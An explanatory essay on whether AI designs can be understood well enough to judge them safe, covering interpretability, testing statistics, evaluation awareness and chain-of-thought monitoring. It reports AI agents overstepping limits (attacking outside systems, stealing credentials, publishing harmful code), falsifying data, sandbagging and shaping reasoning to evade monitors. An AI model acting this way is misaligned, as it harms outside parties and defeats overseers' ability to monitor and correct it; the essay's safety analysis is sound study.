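# Whether humans can understand an AI design well enough to judge it safe

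## What it means to understand an AI design

An AI system's design is everything that determines how the system behaves. Engineers write only part of the design of systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which are at the centre of current arguments about safety. The rest is billions of numbers set by an automatic process called training. Anyone who has to judge whether such a system is safe, or check someone else's judgement, is therefore examining something that clearly works but that nobody can fully explain, even though its developer can read every number inside it. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where the company's researchers publish their work on large language models, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

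How much that matters depends on what "understand" means and which part of the system it applies to. A small example makes both easier to specify.

### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. It starts with a list of numbers that represent the input, such as the pixels of a picture or pieces of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers in its list by other numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results, and adjusts the sums, often by setting negative ones to zero. The new list then goes to the next layer. Once training has ended, the weights stay the same for every input, while the intermediate lists, called activations, change with the input.

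*microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) fits the whole procedure for training and running a miniature language model into 200 lines of Python. The model makes up names. According to a summary by The Daily Compress, *microgpt* (2026), it uses 32,000 example names, 27 possible characters (the letters and one marker for the boundary of a name) and 4,192 weights, which start out random.

Training goes like this. The program picks a name, say Emma, and at each position the network turns the letters so far into 27 probabilities, one for each character that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, the loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the character that really came next. A network that spreads its bets evenly gives every character 1/27, and −ln(1/27) is about 3.3, which is where the loss begins. Next comes some calculus. For each of the 4,192 weights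 the program works out how the loss would change if that weight were a touch larger, and moves the weight a small step the other way. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit of change in the weight).

Then it takes the next name. After 1,000 names the loss has dropped to about 2.37. Since e^2.37 is roughly 10.7, the network's uncertainty is now about the same as in a choice among 11 equally likely characters, down from 27.

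Karpathy's 200-line script specifies the model's architecture, data and objective, but it contains no spelling rules. Whatever the model has learned about names is stored in 4,192 numbers, none of which Karpathy chose. The objective determines only which outputs count as good, not how the model produces them. Commercial models are far larger, but Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency", referring to what his script leaves out. A reader who follows the script knows in outline how people make a frontier model, but still knows almost nothing about what is inside it.

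*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) had drawn the same contrast for image recognition some years earlier. It observes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Students understand the code after a course, but the weights, though also open to them, are far harder to make sense of. There is also no single correct set of weights to learn about. *MLDS* (2021) points out that training has a random element, and that two networks with the same training, the same data and similar test scores may end up with vastly different parameters.

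*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an attempt to have an AI model write a neural network's weights directly, without training. The researchers asked OpenAI's model Astra to write every weight of a small network that reads handwritten digits, in one reply, with no tools and no access to the images. The network has 784 inputs, two layers of 32 units and 10 outputs, which requires about 26,000 numbers. Astra's networks recognised 74–86% of the zeros and ones but only 17–23% of the nines. Ordinary training brings the same architecture to 96.7% accuracy overall. A crude method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reaches 82.0%, which Astra's networks did not match. Astra did better on simple video games, where a few rules such as "track the ball, move under it" are enough to play well and the job is to translate them into weights. People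 train neural networks because nobody knows such rules for most of the tasks they want the networks to do.

### Four objects, only one of them a mystery of this kind

"The AI" can refer to at least four things, and people who argue about whether anyone understands it often mean different ones.

| Object | In microgpt | In a commercial language model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One layer, with room for 4,192 weights | Usually a variant of the Transformer, the standard layout for language models | People specify it |
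| Training process | 32,000 names, 1,000 steps, the rule for adjusting weights | A broad choice of data and a training algorithm | People specify it |
| Learned weights | 4,192 numbers | Billions of numbers | Training produces them |
| Deployed system | A loop that prints new names | The weights plus instructions, tools, permissions and sometimes other copies of the model | People assemble it around weights they did not write |

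Human expertise is strong in the top two rows. Most of the literature is about the difficulty in the third row. The last row deserves more attention than it gets, because the same weights can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with a command line and an internet connection.

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark targeted the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was out of scope, then referred to the other agents as peers: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Someone who had studied only a single copy of the model, however carefully, would not have seen how it behaves among peers.

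That line comes from the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains in capability to systems that use more computing power on these intermediate steps. Like the final answer, a chain of thought is output. It is useful to read, but it may not record everything the network computed along the way.

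### Building, predicting, explaining, changing

People say they understand a machine when they can build it, predict what it will do, explain why it does it, or change it and know what the change will do. With ordinary machinery, someone who has one of these abilities tends to have the others, so people rarely need to distinguish between them.

A car's differential is the set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds in a bend. A machinist can build one from drawings. A mechanic can predict its behaviour from one formula: the casing always turns at the average of the two wheel speeds. If one wheel stands still on dry road while the other spins on ice, the spinning wheel therefore turns twice as fast as the casing. The formula holds because small gears inside the casing sit between the two wheel shafts. On a straight road they push both shafts along equally. In a bend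 they roll, adding to the outer wheel whatever speed they take from the inner one. If someone changes the design by locking the small gears in place, both wheels must turn together, which helps in mud but wears the tyres on tarmac. Anyone who understands how the small gears work can derive the formula and predict the effect of the lock without touching a car.

Meta was able to build Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. When it was current, people shared a question that language models got wrong: which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11? The models answered 9.11. Anyone who had seen this a few times could predict the next wrong answer without knowing its cause. Asking a model about its answer didn't help, because it only produced a longer argument that 9.11 was bigger.

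*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how Transluce, an independent research lab, explained why Llama said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The Transluce researchers had gathered statistics on which kinds of text increased each activation in the model, and had trained a second AI to summarise those statistics in English. When they asked Llama the question, some of the strongest activations were ones usually associated with the September 11 attacks, dates, or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

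With this model, building came first, prediction second, and explanation much later and only for one mistake. "Change with known effect" needs care, because the researchers knew what their change did to the question in front of them but would have had to run the model to learn what it did to a question about the calendar. A mechanic knows beforehand what a change will do to the tyres. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a change with wide effects. Anthropic's researchers found a feature (a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name) for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up. The model then kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations.

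To judge whether an AI is safe, people most need to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Being able to build it matters little, because a company can train a model without understanding it. *Second ever international AI safety report published*, in Computer Weekly, quotes the 2026 safety report as calling the way models acquire capabilities and behave "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Explanation helps by showing which untried cases resemble the tried ones. If dates and verses cause the mistake over 9.11, we should also expect mistakes when a model compares 7.4 with 7.12, but not when it compares 7.4 with 7.3. A list of past errors alone gives much weaker grounds for telling such cases apart.

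Two fields of research pursue these abilities in different ways. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its weights and activations, as in the Transluce work. Formal verification researchers try to produce a machine-checkable proof that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of a property the system is supposed to have. Such a proof is the strictest form of prediction because it applies to every input the specification covers, including those nobody has tested.

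### Turing's pupil and Wiener's clock

The worry that people may not understand machines that learn is as old as the idea of such machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He wrote that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is "a clear mental picture of the state of the machine at each moment".

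In that passage, Turing already treats predicting a machine's behaviour as separate from explaining it, and he does not sound troubled by the difference. He thought intelligent behaviour presumably involved some departure from the complete discipline of computation. But elsewhere in the same paper he describes a small program that should concern a safety inspector. It ran on the Manchester computer, used only 1,000 units of storage, and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Although the program was wholly man-made, Turing "would defy anyone" to learn enough about it from its answers to predict what it would do with untried numbers.

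Ten years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the question of time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discussed draughts programs that paused between games to review the record and re-weight the factors in their play to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the programs could beat their programmers. Wiener wrote that such techniques "remove from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

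Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine they can make, sooner or later, but he worried that this understanding might come too late. A machine that works faster than its critics can think may finish before they understand what it was doing, and then their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that understanding has to develop *pari passu*, at an equal pace, with the machine's performance.

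The Hugging Face incident put outside investigators in roughly this position. VandeHei and Allen quote them as saying that the volume of evidence forced them to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

### Opaque, or open and not yet understood

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that AI models are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions, as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but nobody plans the resulting structure and few can explain it. Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and argues that it keeps developers from ruling out dangerous behaviour they did not intend.

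Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to be catastrophic, also think current AI is opaque and are more pessimistic about fixing that. They compare it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to being able to tackle the big problems in AI. That hundredfold range suggests how little anyone has to base an estimate on.

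Others object to the phrase "black box". James Henry, an amateur researcher, argues in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that it combines the claim that we cannot look inside a model with the claim that we have not finished understanding what we see there. He accepts the second claim and rejects the first. A customer who can only send and receive text does face a black box, but anyone who has the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. He compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists had fully mapped by the 1980s but still argue about. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, with the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models.

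No one in this debate disputes that people can read the numbers inside an AI model, and Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" depends on it. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that although activations carry rich information about a model's computations, "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader". Confusing access with understanding has already caused embarrassment. In 2023, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate later conceded that it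 was not true.

The main disagreement is over whether the ignorance is temporary. The policy writer Dean Ball suspects that some of it is permanent. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that for some systems, even with perfect information, the only way to find out what the system will do is to carry out all the work it would do itself. If trained networks are like that, a complete human-level account of one may not exist. This could well be right, but it may matter less for safety than it seems to. Nobody could predict which number Turing's Manchester program would return, but Turing could be sure that it would have sixteen figures. Someone judging safety usually wants a similar assurance, that certain things will not happen. Irreducibility alone does not settle whether anyone can get that assurance for a large network.

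In 2025, Amodei thought interpretability would probably become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. Two of the leading teams have since changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from the long-term goal of fully understanding models' mechanisms and largely towards work that might help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neither team called full understanding impossible. Lindsey's reasons, which would have been familiar to Wiener, are that models are already misbehaving in ways that need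 investigation now, and that the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

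## How far testing can stand in for understanding

People don't need to explain how a machine works if they can test it until they trust it, and much ordinary trust works this way. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, point out that each of us has some 100 billion neurons that no one can inspect, yet people predict one another well enough to run complex societies. They do this by asking for reasons, changing the question slightly, and noticing when today's answer contradicts yesterday's. Similarly, anaesthetists use drugs every day although scientists still argue about how those drugs remove consciousness. Patients can rely on these drugs because trials and long use have shown what a given dose does.

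If the same holds for AI, slow progress in interpretability is a disappointment for science but not much of a safety problem.

### The ladder of model access

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) starts by defining what someone trusts the system to do. This definition is a contract that specifies a task, the kind of inputs it covers, and a rule for what counts as success. A person judging the system then collects evidence on how likely it is to fulfil that contract.

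How much evidence people can collect about a model depends on their access to it, which Shen ranks by level. At level 0, a person does not know that the model exists, even if it is making decisions about them. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only a little, if at all. At level 2, they can run it at will on any input but cannot see inside it. At level 3, they can also understand its internal workings.

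Shen argues that running a model on a contract's tasks and inputs and looking at the results is enough to find out whether it fulfils the contract. Level 2 allows this, so level 3 is unnecessary. Doctors similarly rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen adds that for anything complicated, knowing the internals is not sufficient either. Programmers test code even after reading it line by line, and medical researchers treat randomised trials as the gold standard however good the theory behind a drug.

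Shen is right that an explanation is only one kind of evidence about behaviour, and often a worse kind than a trial. But the argument depends on testing "at will", which requires a tester who can run the model on the inputs it will receive in use. Shen acknowledges that this is often impossible, and that the tester must then infer from substitutes. Developers of early medical models made such an inference wrongly when they concluded that a model that did well on one hospital's data would do well at another's.

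Shen also grants that interpretability is useful in such cases, because it can get more out of less data and cope with a loosely specified contract. One of Shen's examples is an image model that uses spoons as a cue for the label "chocolate sauce". Anyone who knows this will expect errors on pictures with a spoon but no sauce, which random testing might take a long time to reach.

Our reasons for trusting people don't fully apply to AI either. Chater and Myers note that we trust other people partly because they are built like us, so we can guess at their goals. A language model's account of its reasoning may have no reliable connection to how it produced its answer. Humans also invent reasons after the fact, which is why we cross-examine them instead of taking their word. But Chater and Myers warn that a system could pass every such check and still be deceiving its examiners.

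### How much testing it takes

A model that has passed n tests without a failure might still have a true failure rate above zero, and it is useful to know how high that rate could be.

If the model fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them cleanly is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to e^(−pn). Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

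e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

When a system passes all n tests, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. If the rate were higher, n tests would turn up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 1%.

A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to show that a system fails no more than once in a million uses. A large company could manage this because software can run in many copies at once. Showing no more than one failure in a billion hours, the sort of requirement that applies to aircraft controls, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single unit.

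Most test suites are too small to reliably catch rare failures. A model that fails once in a million uses will pass a 1,000-question test 99.9% of the time. If it then handles 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that testing would take too long to establish the reliability required of software in aircraft and nuclear reactors. They took a target of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units, and one failure is too few for a decent estimate of the failure rate.

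They went on to examine the obvious ways out, and none of them helps enough:

- **Fix the bugs and extrapolate.** Engineers can repair each bug as they find it and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to under 0.001 with six removed. On that trend 23 bugs would have to go before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.
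- **Test faster than real time.** This works for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days are enough. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second. Testers must also establish whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.
- **Write several versions and let them vote.** Voting gives very high reliability only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low failure rates.

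Other specialists in software reliability agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, even though another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

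The required hours of testing are easier to reach for AI than they were for flight software. A million copies of a model running simultaneously would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Most of those hours would come after release, with the public as test subjects, and the count would restart with each new version. A patient company could still reach the total, but the more serious problem is that AI systems violate the assumptions that let a trial without failures count as evidence of safety.

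### Trials that do not add up

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that test inputs are like real ones, and that the subject does not react to the test.

Tests can fail to be independent for ordinary reasons. A tester may learn little more from ten thousand prompts written from one template than from a single prompt. Copies of a model share every weight and therefore every fault. But copies can also influence one another, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, describes a test of this. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task that included a simulated message board filled with instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. With a model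 like Sol, one copy's failure can raise the chance that the next copy fails too, so testers can't calculate the risk from a thousand agents by testing one and multiplying.

The same system card shows how much test results depend on the choice of inputs. For one evaluation, OpenAI took extremely hard hacking exercises and added a way to cheat by attacking infrastructure outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip harmful code into open-source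 projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

So one model, on broadly similar exercises, has a failure rate of 0%, 0.4% or 12%, depending on details that a test designer could easily have set differently. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for the particular mixture of inputs chosen for the test. OpenAI itself writes that a zero in its hacking test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

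Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, got a result that looks much stronger, but it believes that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Its reasons were the short time available and how often Astra wrote that it was in a test. The result came from a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 further runs, where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 6,700.

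### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought and counting the runs in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. In six environments designed to bring out deception and sabotage, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of those from an older model, GPT-5.5, with both models at the same high reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Evaluation awareness had already complicated Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

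A test built to tempt a model into sabotage probably looks like a test. OpenAI tried to get round this by replaying 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra each write that turn afresh, while another AI model simulated the responses of their tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI also gave Sol pairs of real and replayed records and asked it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly picked the Astra replay 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

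In the replay, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol drew 73. In a typical case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is decent evidence that Astra's better record is not just a result of behaving well when it thinks it is being tested. However, this check would miss any task on which a model recognised a test without writing that down.

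People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than outside it, but it could also behave worse. UK AISI noticed that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger.

A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is being tested can still do real damage, because it may be wrong about where it is. Anthropic investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish harmful code on PyPI, an open online library that supplies most of the Python software people install. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet.

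Evaluation awareness does not formally refute Shen, who treats an AI as a deterministic function, a tool that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. The cues that reveal a test are part of the input, so a model can behave differently when tested and still be such a function. Someone who could run the model on exactly the input it would get in real use would see how it behaves there.

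In practice, testers cannot produce the real input in the cases that matter most. Nobody can give a model control of a power grid just to see what it does. When a medical model moves from one hospital to another, the differences between test and use are accidental and may not affect the result. But a model with evaluation awareness can itself distinguish tests from real use, so its behaviour can change exactly where testers have to extrapolate from one to the other. Running more trials of the same kind does not solve this problem. OpenAI writes that evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like contaminated ones, which the model has already seen in training.

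### Reading the chain of thought

All these measurements of awareness depend on the chain of thought. Reading it falls between testing a model from outside and studying its weights. People can read it without knowing how the weights work, and it contains intermediate work that the final answer leaves out.

The way language models compute gives us reason to expect their written reasoning to be informative. A standard model passes its activations through a fixed series of layers for each word, or piece of a word, that it writes. A calculation with more steps than the layers allow has to use the text as a scratchpad. If a harmful plan needs that many steps, parts of it should appear in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. They also warned that the opportunity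 might be fragile and that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour.

In practice, a second AI model, the monitor, reads most of the tested model's reasoning. The monitor is most useful when the model's actions alone are ambiguous. For example, researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A sandbagging model gives the same wrong answers as a model that can't do the task, and the monitor might be able to tell them apart only from their reasoning.

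OpenAI has evaluations for how well a monitor can judge a model's behavior from its reasoning or its actions. In some, the researchers plant a hint in a question, check whether it changed the model's answer, and test whether the monitor can detect the hint's influence. Others ask the monitor to identify the steps a model took to solve a problem, or to say whether it cheated on a coding task. Monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only actions, and they generally do better when the model writes more reasoning.

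On these evaluations, Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This is mostly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes at length, but there are exceptions. On one set of health questions, for example, the change OpenAI had planted shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change.

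Astra scored better than Sol with monitors that saw only its actions, but part of that gain is not reassuring. In one exercise, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, so the monitor caught Astra more often. According to OpenAI, Astra was no less inclined to hide the leak, only worse at doing so.

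A more worrying change is the rise in what OpenAI calls controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. Low controllability makes monitoring more reliable, because it suggests that the model could not easily clean up its reasoning if it tried. To measure it, the researchers give models a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to alternate capital and small letters. When the chain of thought was about 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, the researchers asked which official was known as the masked man on the white horse, and told the model to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window in its chain of thought, then answered correctly.

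Text about the mug gives a monitor no information about how Astra reached the answer. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. In one such test, a specialised monitor caught nearly all the sabotage attempts. It had access to the full record of reasoning and actions and was tuned to raise the alarm easily.

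Reassuringly, Astra does not seem able to hide reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text, so if a task requires written reasoning, people can read it. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that Astra can do without writing anything down.

How reassuring that is depends on how many such tasks there are, and the number is growing. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long they take people, may have increased about tenfold. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes this partly to better basic training, finding that models reason better without writing when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it fell from 27 to about 11 in the microgpt example. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought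 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence for the same strong correlation. The post adds that changes in architecture can have the same effect, and that Astra is reportedly a "looped" model, which runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything.

If that is right, the scratchpad could become less useful without anyone being careless, because the first stage of training is meant to lower the loss. OpenAI also finds that later stages, in which models learn from rewards or from text written by other models, can make them better at controlling what they write. It expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

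This extends beyond one company's models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Lindsey had noted the same trend at Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a section on controllability, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

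OpenAI still released Astra, mainly on the grounds that it does better than Sol on alignment tests, which made the company confident despite the loss of monitorability. This reasoning is somewhat circular. Researchers read the chain of thought to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested, so less informative reasoning makes good test results harder to interpret. The replay of employees' tasks is particularly affected, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there by reading the models' reasoning, and a model that writes less gives the judge less to flag. This could explain some of the drop from 73 serious flags to 34, but is unlikely to explain all of it, since stealing a credential or disabling a safeguard also shows up in a model's actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

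### Where a test record is enough

A test is most conclusive when the system fails it. If Sol attacks a forbidden target in a realistic exercise, it is capable of doing so, and that conclusion requires no assumptions about independence or sample size.

Comparisons between models are the next most useful result. In one set of simulated office tasks, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data 18.8% of the time, and Astra 3.4%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the testers deliberately chose treacherous tasks. The gap is large enough to matter to anyone choosing between the two models, but it matters less if Astra is also more likely to detect that it is being tested.

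For some uses, testing can replace understanding. A company that wants a model to sort incoming invoices by department can run it on 3,000 of last month's invoices, have clerks check the results and, if they find no errors, put the error rate below 1 in 1,000. Because the test inputs are real invoices, there is little in them that would let the model distinguish the test from normal use. Staff notice misplaced invoices and lose only a few minutes to each. The clerks can keep checking a sample every week in case the invoices change. Shen's argument applies in full here, and a complete explanation of the model's weights would add almost nothing.

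Each of those conditions can be partly met. When OpenAI gave Astra a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, as it does by default for users, unauthorised transactions still occurred in 4.3% of the treacherous office tasks. That record may be good enough for an assistant that drafts orders for a person to approve, but not for one that spends money unsupervised. It is no evidence of how safely an agent would act with lasting access to a company's network, where a failure might be rare, hard to notice and impossible to undo. A developer who wants to use a model there can cut its permissions until the worst failure is tolerable, or look for evidence that does not come from sampling its behaviour, such as an estimate of the rate of rare failures calculated from its weights.

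## How large a network has been fully understood

To calculate a network's failure rate from its weights, someone has to know how those weights produce its behaviour, with no important part left out. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an idea of how far anyone has got. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. The next one they worked on seriously has 432, and they did not manage to explain it fully. For comparison, microgpt, which only makes up names, has 4,192.

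ARC's standard is unusually strict, and people have understood larger networks by looser standards. But meeting a looser standard may not be enough to calculate how often a network will fail.

### Putting a number on understanding

For the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, one deduced from the weights rather than generalised from sample runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how strict this standard is. Suppose a rough argument from a network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would now give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate counts those 100 inputs as 1 but keeps 0 for all the others, because there has been no argument that they are similar.

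This looks perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes sense for a model that might recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere.

A mechanistic estimate can be useless. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC therefore needs to score estimates. One of its methods, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence after someone has explained it. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

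The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Now someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE now adds only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, so the total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107 bits. They then notice that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Since "something or its negation" is always true, the outputs are no longer surprising. Only the bits for checking the pattern remain: 1 for the last gate, 15 for the placing of the NOTs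 and 7 for the pairing of ANDs with ORs, or 23 in total.

ARC calls a network fully understood, and stops looking for a better explanation, when this total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If only one random network in 1,024 did as well as the trained one, picking one that good would take 10 bits. Some of the behaviour may still look like luck, but no more than the search for good weights can account for.

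The weak point is that nobody has an exact count of those bits. The space needed to store the weights gives an upper limit, and ARC has to judge how far below that limit the actual count is.

### Ten weights

ARC has worked longest on the AlgZoo networks that read a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second largest. The smallest of these networks reads two numbers, so it only has to report the position of the smaller one.

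It has two neurons, which start at zero. Each time it reads a number x, it updates them by the rule

new h = ReLU(A × old h + b × x)

where h is the pair of neuron values and ReLU sets negative values to zero. After the last number it computes one score for each position, C × h, and the position with the higher score is its answer. The table b holds two weights, and A and C hold four each, which makes ten.

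ARC found a hand-made version that is always right. It has b = (1, −1), A with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and C with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the inputs are 5 and then 3, its neurons hold (5, 0) after the first number. The second step gives ReLU(−5 + 3) = 0 and ReLU(5 − 3) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, where the 3 is.

Training found a less tidy version of the same design. Call the two numbers x₀ and x₁, and let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger. ARC proved from the signs and rough sizes of the weights that

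Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in different regions of the plane of possible inputs.

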